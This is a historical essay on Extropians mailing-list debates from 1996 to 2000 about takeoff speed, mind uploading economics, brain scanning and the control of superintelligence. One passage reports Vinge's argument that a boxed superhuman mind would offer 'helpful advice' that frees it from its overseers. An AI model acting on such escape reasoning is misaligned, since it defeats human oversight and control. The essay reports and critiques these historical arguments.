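# Takeoff, mind uploading and the control of superintelligence: debates on the Extropians list, 1996 to 2000

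## The Extropians list and the ideas its members started from

The Extropians list was an email discussion group for people who expected technology to transform the human condition and wanted it to. Its subscribers argued about extending human life, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them (cryonics), building things atom by atom (nanotechnology), and creating minds far more capable than any human's. Several subscribers later shaped the academic and public debate about artificial intelligence (AI).

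The list grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine started in 1988 by Tom Morrow and Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California. "Extropy" was their metaphorical opposite of entropy. They printed fifty copies of the first issue, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel 2000), a sceptical portrait by an AI researcher who knew some of the members. Goertzel and James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, both date the email list to 1991. The Extropy Institute, which came to run the list, was founded in 1992, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom 2005). Bostrom, who took part in the list, thought it was perhaps the most important thing the institute ran. He admitted that the quality of the messages varied a good deal, but held that the best exchanges were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

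Goertzel reported that most members were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, which is relevant to their debates about who should control a powerful machine. Outsiders found them strange. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British *Observer*, McClellan (1995) called the group a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult", and some members soon used the word "cult" too.

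In December 1996 Lyle Burkhead (1996), a regular on the Extropians list, complained in *THIS IS NOT PHILOSOPHY!* that it carried 50 to 100 messages a day and that any argument of several steps got lost among them. The archive's index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633 messages, or about 53 a day. Very few of the subject lines concern superintelligent machines. Members that month wrote about genetically modified rice, the safety of soy, the FBI's email surveillance, copyright, gun laws and telomeres.

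A few people did most of the arguing about machine intelligence. Robin Hanson had worked on AI before he turned to economics, and in 1994 he had published an essay on how copied human brains would affect wages. Anders Sandberg was studying computational neuroscience in Stockholm, and Eugene Leitl wrote from a university address in Munich. Nick Bostrom was a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics. Hal Finney was a programmer who worked on the encryption software PGP. Billy Brown appears mainly in the exchanges of 1998 and 1999. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked alone and had no degree, was seventeen when he appeared on the list in 1996.

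### What survives of the list

The list's messages are archived at lucifer.com. That site blocked search engines, so Wei Dai, one of the original participants, put up a mirror that they could index. By one later count, the archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors.

It is unclear how far back the public record should go. Luke Muehlhauser, who traced the early history of ideas about AI risk, reported that subscribers had agreed to keep messages from before 1998 private, and he collected only later ones. Dai pointed out that the archive nevertheless contains messages from 1996 and 1997. Burkhead (1997), in *Extropianism in the Memetic Ecosystem*, mentions a thread on "the old list", so the list had apparently restarted by then. The agreement may have covered only the earlier list, though this is a guess. Either way, the first five years are largely missing, and the surviving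 record begins after members had started debating these ideas. In late 1996 they were already referring to earlier discussions of what "singularity" meant.

The dates also need some care. Messages in the August 2000 index are dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computer clocks were wrong. Who quotes whom is a safer guide to the order of an argument. Selected threads also can't show what most subscribers thought, because the people who wrote most about the singularity were those who cared most about it, and subscribers who only read the list left no record of their views.

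### The vocabulary

An upload, now usually called a whole brain emulation, is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Bostrom describes three steps: scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps by photographing thin slices of it under powerful microscopes; reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron; then run the result on a very large computer. Members disagreed about whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

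A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human. List members often called one an "SI" or a "Power", a word from Vernor Vinge's fiction. In *SI: Unimaginative extrapolations*, Yudkowsky (1996) jokingly expanded "SI" as singularity, superintelligence or "superstitiousidiocy".

Unlike uploading, which starts from an existing mind, seed AI (Yudkowsky's term) starts from a design. As Goertzel explains it, a programmer first writes a fairly simple program of moderate intelligence that can modify its own code, and the program then repeatedly makes itself smarter.

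Members of the list disagreed most about how long that climb would take. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in hours, days or months, too fast for society to respond. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, with many parties advancing together.

Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, recorded two senses of "singularity" in use on the list. Some members meant a literally infinite rate of progress. Others meant a horizon, a point in history past which earlier people could not understand how things would be. Finney observed that by the second definition we are in the middle of a singularity now, since people of a few thousand years ago would find most of what we do incomprehensible.

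### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge, a novelist and a mathematician at San Diego State University, had popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might together wake up as a superhuman intelligence. The link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on faster hardware, and based on the steady trend in hardware, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

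Vinge used a comparison with evolution to argue that the change would be sudden. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, while humans run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster than we do would outpace us by a similar margin, and they could also work on designing still better minds. He took this last idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task could also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

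Vinge also gave reasons why none of this might happen. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected hardware equal to the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally assumed, and that the computers of the day therefore fell short by as much as a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, hardware progress might level off too soon and the singularity would never happen. Vinge therefore argued only that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation confers such a military and economic advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first.

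Vinge's passage on confinement mattered most for the later debates. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed keeping a superhuman mind inside rules or physical barriers and examining its output before anyone used it. Vinge thought this "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine a person locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The argument assumes only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-level mind run fast. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, just as a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years might still arrive at no human insight.

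Vinge also objected to building rules into the mind itself, like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted rivals, which competition would then favour. This argument is economic, and it weakens if one builder is far ahead of the rest. The house analogy, by contrast, assumes a prisoner who wants to leave, so it does not apply to a mind with no such wish.

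### "Singularity-worship"

Three and a half years later, Yudkowsky urged people to bring about the singularity that Vinge had forecast. On 18 November 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the list about two web pages he considered of interest to everyone on Earth. "Staring Into the Singularity" tried to show how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. He reasoned that we do not know what life is for but smarter minds could find out, so the best thing to do meanwhile is to bring them about.

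By the end of the month Yudkowsky wanted help with a form letter to spread the idea, under the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". Finney replied with courteous doubts about nearly every item in the outline. He thought both AI and uploading were very uncertain within three decades, because AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s and uploading needed breakthroughs in many fields. Those three decades have now passed, and his doubts have proved justified about uploading but not about AI. He added that if everyone's thinking sped up tenfold, progress would look ten times faster by the clock but no faster to the people living through it. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Yudkowsky (1996) replied that he had asked for help with packaging, not for a discussion of the issues.

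The row began in a thread on cryonics. Members were discussing the cost of revival, and Yudkowsky wrote that after the singularity all costs would be effectively zero. Sandberg (1996) lost patience in *Re: Suspended Animation*. He wrote that too many members saw the singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself", when it had no more real support than the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat. He asked to see a well-researched paper on the subject, if one existed. He compared the believers to old pulp writers whose lone inventor builds the first spaceship in his backyard, when the real one took thousands of engineers. Repairing frozen cells is hard, but one can at least say what it requires, which nobody could do for the singularity.

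In *Singularity-worship*, which gave the dispute its name, Eric Watt Forste (1996) pretended to confuse the singularity with the Rapture and complained that no one agreed on what the singularity was, when it would come or whether it would be good. Burkhead's objection was weaker. He believed he could prove that AI was an illusion and that there would be no singularity, but he thought the list was the wrong place for the proof.

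In *Re: Singularity-worship*, his long answer of 2 December, Yudkowsky (1996) argued that a Singularity will happen. He had learned from reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that the work of someone smarter than you is almost impossible to comprehend, and from programming that being smarter in an area makes progress there vastly faster. He held that the same applies to the work of enhancing intelligence, and concluded, "It follows that there will be a Singularity." This doesn't quite follow from his evidence, which was his own experience, including a program that had taken him days to write on Prozac and fifteen minutes to fix afterwards. Such experience shows that differences in ability matter a great deal, but not whether anyone can produce the first real enhancement, or whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

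Yudkowsky's tone did not help. He told the list that he might be wrong, but that if he said they were wrong, they almost certainly were. When challenged, he argued in a second *Singularity-worship* message that evening that it is easier to show that someone else's forecast fails than to establish your own, because one faulty step is enough to defeat a chain of reasoning. The point is fair, but it applies equally to his own three steps.

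Posting as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), Damien Sullivan objected in *Re: Singularity-worship* that a rising curve may eventually flatten. He borrowed three imaginary programming languages from Hofstadter's book. The first can only run loops whose length is fixed in advance. The second can loop without limit, so it can compute anything that any computer can. The third is supposed to be more powerful still, but as far as anyone knows, no such language exists. Sullivan suggested that humans may already be at the second level. If so, Powers would invent things that we never would in any practical span of time, but we could understand the results, at least in principle.

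In his *Singularity-worship* message of 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky replied to Sullivan by describing a mind with enough computing power to turn each generation's complex ideas into simple building blocks for the next. Such a mind would eventually take in all human knowledge at a glance, as we take in a picture. A human would need billions of years of work to match that, so Yudkowsky argued that equivalence in principle makes no practical difference. This is a strong reply to Sullivan, though Yudkowsky conceded in the same message that it was an open question whether such a mind would have qualitatively new kinds of thought. Another member objected that "intelligence" is a bundle of separate skills. In his reply of 4 December, Yudkowsky accepted that people differ skill by skill but kept the general measure.

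The exchange also produced an early argument about whether superintelligence would be safe, and Yudkowsky was then on the optimistic side. He wrote in the message of 3 December that most goals serve other goals, and that a mind smart enough to question all of them would keep asking for justifications until it reached a goal that justified itself. He saw reason to expect that goal to be the same for every observer. He concluded that the Powers would be ethical, and that building Laws of Robotics into them could backfire badly. Sullivan had already asked who would be doing the valuing, since to him the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. The argument does not show that a self-justifying goal exists, or that human survival would be part of it. Yudkowsky partly admitted this, and added that if our lives had no objective meaning he did not, ethically speaking, care if the Powers used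 us for spare atoms. Late in the month Hara Ra (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

Much of the thread was about how believing in the singularity affects people, more than whether it would come. James Rogers (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, called the belief an excuse for doing nothing. Yudkowsky found this baffling, since he was telling people to hurry. His order of work put enhancing human intelligence first and AI last, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI. This is the reverse of what his later reputation suggests. Peter McCluskey agreed that the idea motivated people, arguing that a more sudden change made it easier to imagine one person shifting the future from hostile minds to friendly ones. Sandberg (1996) replied to McCluskey with a guess that 95% of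 people would instead be frightened by the responsibility and ask their politicians to make sure the singularity never happened.

McCluskey had also admitted that the prospect of a singularity made him more complacent about cryonics research. Leitl (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replied that such complacency had already done harm. He wrote that growth curves can flatten and delay a singularity indefinitely, and that people who had counted on one would then die without a decent method of preservation. Paul Wakfer (1996), who was promoting cryonics research, wrote in *Re: Singularity-worship* that it was insane to look forward to a singularity and do nothing about surviving to see it.

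In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) conceded one point to Sandberg, that the idea of the Singularity could make people passive. He told the list about a professor he knew, who worked on breeding more efficient chickens. The professor had read "Staring Into the Singularity", liked it, and wondered aloud whether to retire, since everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky talked him out of it. Yudkowsky credited Sandberg with the original warning about "cultishness, and passivity", apparently from memory, as the phrase is not in the message with which Sandberg began the dispute.

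Sandberg remained unconvinced. In January 1999 another member, Chris Wolcomb, sorted opinions into four groups, according to whether people thought the singularity was inevitable and how soon, if ever, they wanted it. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Singularity: Just Say No!*, asked where the scheme put people who did not believe it was inevitable and had no view on whether they wanted it.

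## Uploads: how a brain might be copied and what the copies would earn, 1994 to 2000

Sandberg complained that nobody could say what the singularity required. List members could at least name the steps of uploading, and one of them, Robin Hanson, had already worked out what it might do to wages. In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay published in *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to write human-level AI. List members were still arguing about the essay six years later. It grew out of *Down and Out in Nanoland* (1990), Hanson's message to an internet newsgroup on nanotechnology, which opened with the claim that most people in a world of fabulous wealth might live near the edge of poverty.

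### Why copies would be poor

After nine years in AI research, Hanson suspected that designing a mind from scratch was among the hardest design tasks people would ever face. If so, computers might match the brain's raw power long before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence. Copying a brain takes less understanding, because researchers would need only a scan and a good enough model of each small unit, such as a synapse or a cell. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works if they know the language it uses.

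As long as human-level AI is too hard to build, human minds remain the scarce input in most production, and whoever can supply more of them cheaply stands to make a great deal of money.

Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. The copy needs no savings, because it can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

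Suppose, using invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. A copy must pay $8,000 a year on its hardware loan and $4,000 for energy and upkeep, and it wants another $8,000 to find life worthwhile. Its minimum wage is therefore $20,000. The first copy earns $80,000 more than that, and the second earns almost as much. Each new copy lowers the wage a little, but copying remains profitable until the wage reaches $20,000. If another upload would accept $15,000, her copies keep multiplying after the first lawyer's have stopped, and most contract lawyers end up being copies of her. If the price of hardware then halves, her minimum drops to $11,000 and the wage falls to the same level.

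Hanson argued that wages would fall even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, as long as a few were willing and could not conspire to keep wages up. Jobs in trades where no upload had trained would not be safe for long either, since a copy could borrow money to learn one. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so he thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Space would not limit the number of uploads much. He calculated that a body 7 millimetres tall could house a brain running about 260 times faster than ours, and that billions of such people could live and work in one high-rise, given enough power and cooling.

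Hanson then argued that values would change to suit these conditions. Natural selection still acts on human values, but slowly compared with how fast the world changes. It would act faster on uploads, because a copy starts as an adult with almost exactly its parent's values. As wages fell, the uploads who kept copying themselves would be those who valued life even when it was hard, and lenders would speed this up by seeking out the borrowers most likely to repay. Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gave a line of copies the best long-run return, rather than copying for its own sake, because a line that multiplied recklessly would waste its money. Attitudes to death would also change. Some uploads would refuse to make a copy for a risky venture if the copy would probably run out of money and lose its hardware. Those who thought this little worse than forgetting a party because they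 were drunk would leave more descendants.

Even so, Hanson opposed a ban. He argued that some other country would develop uploads anyway, or people would make them in secret. Computers would also keep getting cheaper, so when uploading came, the first few dozen uploads could fill almost every job before anyone else could afford a scan. Delay would therefore make the change more sudden and more unequal. He thought politicians should instead tax uploads and compensate the people who lost out, though he noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes, or treating uploads as property, might provoke a revolt. His argument against delay is incomplete, because a society could use the extra years to build the institutions he recommended, such as markets in which people sell part of their future wages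 for shares in mutual funds.

### The first objections

In September 1996, in a thread called "The Poor Masses", list members debated whether a rich future would have to support a growing number of destitute people. Sandberg thought that a being should reproduce only if it could guarantee its offspring a minimum of resources, and asked how to get to a world where everyone did so. Damien Sullivan suggested a massive one-time redistribution, then doubted that there was enough usable wealth to go round. Hara Ra pointed out that birth rates fall wherever people live well. Hanson called this a breathing space, since groups with large families would come to dominate in the long run. He added that economic growth might soon outpace any possible birth rate, but that uploads would remove the limit on how fast a population could grow. Dan Clemmensen did not see why uploads should multiply faster than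 biological people. Hanson replied that uploads are easily copied because they are digital.

A year later, in "The Upload Economy", a member proposed that uploads would sell parts of themselves, so that a buyer who liked your sense of humour could paste it into their own mind. Sandberg replied that his sense of humour was a property of his whole neural network, so it would be hard to copy separately. He agreed with Hanson that uploads would be indivisible at first, but expected this to change once people learned to reverse-engineer their own minds. The possibility of dividing uploads limits Hanson's economics, as he acknowledged in his 1994 essay, because the lowest wage a worker will accept depends on what makes a whole life worth living, which doesn't apply to a detached skill.

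### A growth model with machine workers

On 30 September 1998 Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, told the list that he had finally done a formal analysis, covering both uploads and AIs. The model in the paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Hanson changed the model by setting L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can replace a human worker.

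At first machine workers cost more than they can earn, so nobody builds them. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers become cheap enough, investors build them until each earns only as much as any other computer. From then on the price of computers sets the wage. If interest rates hold steady and computer prices halve every two years, wages also halve every two years, and they can fall below what a human needs to live.

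The growth rate in this model is

g = (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, n that of the human population, and d the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson chose cautious values: a of 1% a year, n of 1.5%, exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers. Prices that halve every two years make d about 35%. The result is growth of 4.3% a year, so the economy doubles every 16 years. When machines can do all the work, labour's 0.25 moves over to computers. The αn term disappears, γ becomes 0.27, and growth jumps to 45% a year, with a doubling every 18 months. The tenfold increase comes from replacing an input that grows by 1.5% a year with one that gets rapidly cheaper.

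In a second version, computers take over jobs one by one, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Wages can then rise for a long time before they fall, which would make the forecast consistent with two centuries in which machines mostly raised wages. So steadily rising wages today are poor evidence against the forecast.

The wage result is more fragile than the growth result. Hanson considered a world in which people still pay for some services only because a human performs them, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05. The economy then doubles every 27 months, which is still very fast, but human wages rise too. A lasting preference for human waiters, priests or athletes might therefore be enough to reverse the wage forecast.

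Several members took the paper to predict general poverty. Hanson replied to Mike Lorrey that he had not said "poverty for all". His results were compatible with humans getting all the consumption or getting no more per head than the machines, depending on who owned the capital. Yudkowsky objected that growth like this would probably end in the violent death of a large part of mankind, since rivals would race to arm first. Hanson was unconvinced that faster technology makes wars worse, and asked how a forecast of war contradicted a forecast about wages. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but a model of steady growth is of little use if the growth leads to a war that ends it.

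The paper also cites a separate projection from Hanson's study of economic history that the economy would begin doubling every year or two around 2025, with large uncertainty. The world economy has not sped up in this way. But economists have returned to his result about wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that once AI can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses the same kind of production equation to argue that it is plausible, though not certain, that wages would fall below subsistence.

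### Who would gain

The fullest dispute came in July 2000. Robert Bradbury, another list member, thought the first uploads would need a room full of hardware and a lot of electricity, so they would remain research tools for 10 to 15 years. In *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) replied that he was assuming uploads would become cheap enough to undercut human wages before strong AI arrived, and substantially before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. On those assumptions, companies would make most of the first uploads and fill the available jobs with them. Bradbury suggested that campaigners might persuade customers to prefer services from real people. Hanson thought this was crazy when an employer could hire a human for $50,000 a year or an upload for $500.

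Hal Finney expected trouble sooner. If uploading killed the original, he argued, the law would have to change a great deal before companies could do it for profit. People who stood to lose their jobs would also vote for restrictions, as many already did over immigration. Hanson granted that this was possible. He thought much depended on how much of people's wealth came from something other than their own wages, and on whether countries that banned uploads could tolerate watching others grow rich.

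Billy Brown objected that Hanson had counted uploads as workers but forgotten that they would also be customers, whose spending would support wages. Hanson pointed to the growth model, which includes that spending and still predicts falling wages.

Hanson had written that poverty among copies would not be bad from their own point of view, because they had chosen many poor copies over one rich one. Finney's next, harder objection was that each upload decides only about its own copies, but every copy lowers the wages of all the others. He imagined that every upload would prefer a world with a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to one with a million copies earning a thousand. Each might still agree to make one or two more, and together they would end up in the world with a million copies.

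Hanson answered that this was a "pecuniary externality", an effect on other people that works only through prices. When wages fall, workers lose and whoever buys their work gains by the same amount, so the fall itself wastes nothing. He added that some redistribution exists that would leave every creature, upload or not, better off. Bradbury asked why anyone would welcome copies that were going to put them out of a job. On 17 July Hanson laid out his reasoning in five steps:

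1. Competition generally makes some groups lose.
2. In the simplest standard models, the winners gain more than the losers lose.
3. So if someone could work out how much each person won or lost, extra transfers could make everyone better off.
4. Typically nobody arranges such transfers, though governments and courts sometimes do.
5. Even without them, people could come out ahead by diversifying their assets enough.

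The first three steps are standard economics, but they don't rebut Finney's argument. In his example the copies earn a billion dollars in total either way. In the crowded world their employers get a thousand times as many workers for the same money, and the copies get a worse life than the one they preferred. Society could therefore gain overall even if the copies were caught in the trap he described.

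Under the fourth step, the transfers usually don't happen, so the argument depends on the fifth, which works only for people who already own something. The copies in Hanson's own example start in debt. Most humans would be badly placed too, because the 1994 essay assumes that most wealth still consists of people's ability to work, which uploads would make cheap. Hanson's remedy was for people to sell part of their future wages in advance. But buyers who expected uploads would pay little for those wages, so people would have to sell before the danger became obvious. Hanson had also predicted that many would fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

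These questions came up again in 2006, when Hanson debated the essay by email with James Hughes, a bioethicist who had called it a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a book two years earlier. Hughes asked Hanson to consider the scenario from the position of the billions who live on a few dollars a day, and wanted redistribution from rich to poor. Hanson said he was open to redistribution but asked who the poor would be, since a single copy might have almost nothing while its million-copy family was among the richest. Humans, he said, would have far more money than uploads but would also need far more to stay alive. He guessed that an unregulated upload wage might be a dollar a year, and doubted that regulation could raise it more than tenfold, because the incentive to evade the rules would grow with every increase.

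Hughes was willing to limit copying, arguing that people who do not exist yet have no rights. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living is good, so preventing vast numbers of such lives would be a serious loss. Economics cannot settle this disagreement, because even Hanson's claim that every creature could be better off depends on comparing the copies with a world in which most of them would never have existed.

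### Leitl on scanning a brain

Hanson left it to others to work out how to take a brain apart, and Leitl described a method on 28 March 1997. Technicians would vitrify the brain, cooling it so that the tissue turns to glass without forming ice crystals. They would then strip it away layer by layer with a vacuum, flashes of ultraviolet light or plasma. They would image each new surface with an atomic force microscope, which traces the surface's shape with a very fine tip. Software would process the images as they came in and keep only useful features, such as each cell's connections and type. Leitl expected the result to fit on a roomful of optical tape.

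The method destroys the brain. Leitl did not think gradual uploading was possible, and he did not believe in tiny machines that would repair frozen tissue atom by atom. He argued that filtering out freezing damage in the scan data is far easier than mending it in the tissue. He also pointed out the largest gap in the plan, which was that nobody knew the smallest set of features the scan had to capture.

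On 2 January 1999 Leitl returned to the subject in "Paths to Uploading", a thread in which Brown and Sandberg also argued about the pace of change. He doubted that scanning needed any new kind of sensor, and thought the hard part would be making existing instruments small and running enormous numbers of them in parallel. He suggested proving the method first on *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, though he noted that its small size makes it hard to record from its cells.

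In 1997 Leitl had guessed that insect uploads running in real time were some 50 years away, perhaps less, and that building a more-than-human artificial mind from scratch looked much easier than uploading a person. This is the opposite of Hanson's premise, and it worried Leitl. In the 1999 message he warned that all of humanity could "jump off the cliff" if somebody foolishly created the conditions for a superintelligence before uploading was widely available. He said such a mind would take much less computing power and knowledge than an upload. He gave little other support for the warning in that message, but in 2000 he supported it with an argument from evolution.

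### Brain emulation in 2026

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress since then. It distinguishes an emulation, which behaves like the original because it reproduces the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only matches the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation in this sense. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up.

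Mapping has advanced most. The cost of reconstructing a neuron and its connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original *C. elegans* map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Measuring what the neurons do is much harder, and no one has yet recorded every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain at once. A map made from dead tissue also reveals little about how strong each connection is or which chemicals act on it, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody can yet reliably infer function from structure. Leitl's question about the minimum set of features is still open. Models of his worm now reproduce specific behaviours but remain unfinished, and the companion guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) imagines sceptics complaining that there is "still no convincing digital worm".

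In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself under the control of a model of 139,255 neurons, wired according to a map of a real fly's brain. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the fly cannot form memories because the connections in the model never change. The copies in Hanson's argument, however, have to learn on the job. In September HHMI Janelia, the University of Cambridge and Google published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026) that the work took ten years and included 44 person-years of human proofreading.

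Within days people had connected the map to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. He wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly. Leitl's guess of about 2047 for insects may still prove too late. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that brains with under a million neurons could be faithfully emulated within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating one is likely a few decades away.

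AI is now helping to build copies of brains. A student put the new fly map into the game *Minecraft* in two days with the help of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model. Hanson had expected people to copy brains because they could not write minds. But when Bradbury suggested in July 2000 that AI might take the uploads' jobs first, Hanson agreed that it was possible. He still defended the upload scenario at length in a later book, *The Age of Em*, where he expected cheap emulations "within perhaps a century".

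If AI comes before uploads, much of the 1994 essay no longer applies. Nobody races to be among the first people scanned, and no human volunteers are selected for their willingness to accept the hardest life. The argument about wages still holds, because it requires only workers that can be copied for the price of hardware, and the 1998 model applies equally to uploads and AIs. If anything, ownership matters more, because an upload keeps part of its wage to live on, whereas an AI system's earnings go to whoever owns or rents it. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson advised readers who expected AI before uploads to prepare in the same way, by diversifying or, if they couldn't, by saving more.

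## How fast superintelligence would arrive: the exchanges of 1998 and 1999

In Hanson's growth model the economy doubles every 18 months once machines can do all the work. Some list members expected a hard takeoff, which would be over in days. In September 1998, shortly before he announced the model, Hanson tried to find out why. He thought conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. So, as he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. They included the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, along with most of the list's regular debaters. Thirteen sent comments and Vinge answered them. Anyone could join the argument on the list from 6 to 20 September.

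### Vinge's claim and Hanson's complaint

Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, thought we might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds even if we could not understand them. Vinge had called the world after the singularity unknowable, and people often said that such minds would be as far above us as we are above insects. Finney replied that insects do predict us in the few ways that matter to them. A butterfly avoids people as it avoids any large animal, often with good reason.

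Vinge had by then settled for "qualitatively less understandable", and Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, wrote that he could hardly object to that. The remaining question was timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might build superhuman AI, and a world we can't picture, if they had another billion years. Vinge expected the AI within a few decades and the unimaginable world within a few years after that. The only argument Hanson could find for this timing was Vinge's comparison with evolution, which Hanson took to mean that faster processors bring faster progress. He objected that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers became enormously faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress.

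Finney suggested that computers were still too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. If their total power kept growing, it would pass that of all human brains in a few decades, and then become thousands and later millions of times greater. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

On 16 September Vinge himself replied, through Hanson. He divided the future into three cases: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognize), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. If he were betting, which he called really foolish, he would rank the possibilities as follows:

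1. A very hard takeoff, in which intelligence arises from huge numbers of small, interconnected computing processes.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. Two outcomes tied: people amplify their own intelligence with machines, or humanity and its machines gradually become one superorganism, an idea Vinge took from the writer Gregory Stock.

Vinge gave no probabilities and little argument for the order. Hanson gave up the same day, writing "O.K. Uncle." As far as he could tell, Vinge's concept meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He said Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but didn't include them in the concept and would not defend them. Hanson's complaint was fair, because a claim that allows for a takeoff lasting either hours or centuries can't be proved wrong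 about speed.

### The computing-speed argument

Two days later Hanson turned to the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, a passage in Yudkowsky's "Staring Into the Singularity". Human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Suppose that computers as intelligent as people take over the research. They need two years for the first doubling. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year by our calendar, the next takes six months, and so on:

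2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years computing speed would be infinite. No real machine could reach infinite speed, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and would leave the computers a thousand times faster than at the start.

The sum depends on each doubling taking the same amount of thought as the last, and on the researchers never waiting for anything except their own thinking. Leitl had already disputed the starting point in November 1996, arguing that computer power was no longer doubling every two years because the speed at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising.

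Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast computers improved. If it was everybody's, progress should have sped up as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 and the doubling time had not shortened to match. If it was only that of hardware researchers, their growing numbers should have shortened the doubling time over the previous half century, and he did not think they had. He also doubted that hiring twice as many researchers the following year would halve it. These objections are strong against a general rule that more thinking means faster progress, but weaker against Yudkowsky's case, because one researcher who thinks a thousand times faster avoids the problem of a thousand extra researchers getting in one another's way, though that researcher would still have to wait for a factory to make the chip.

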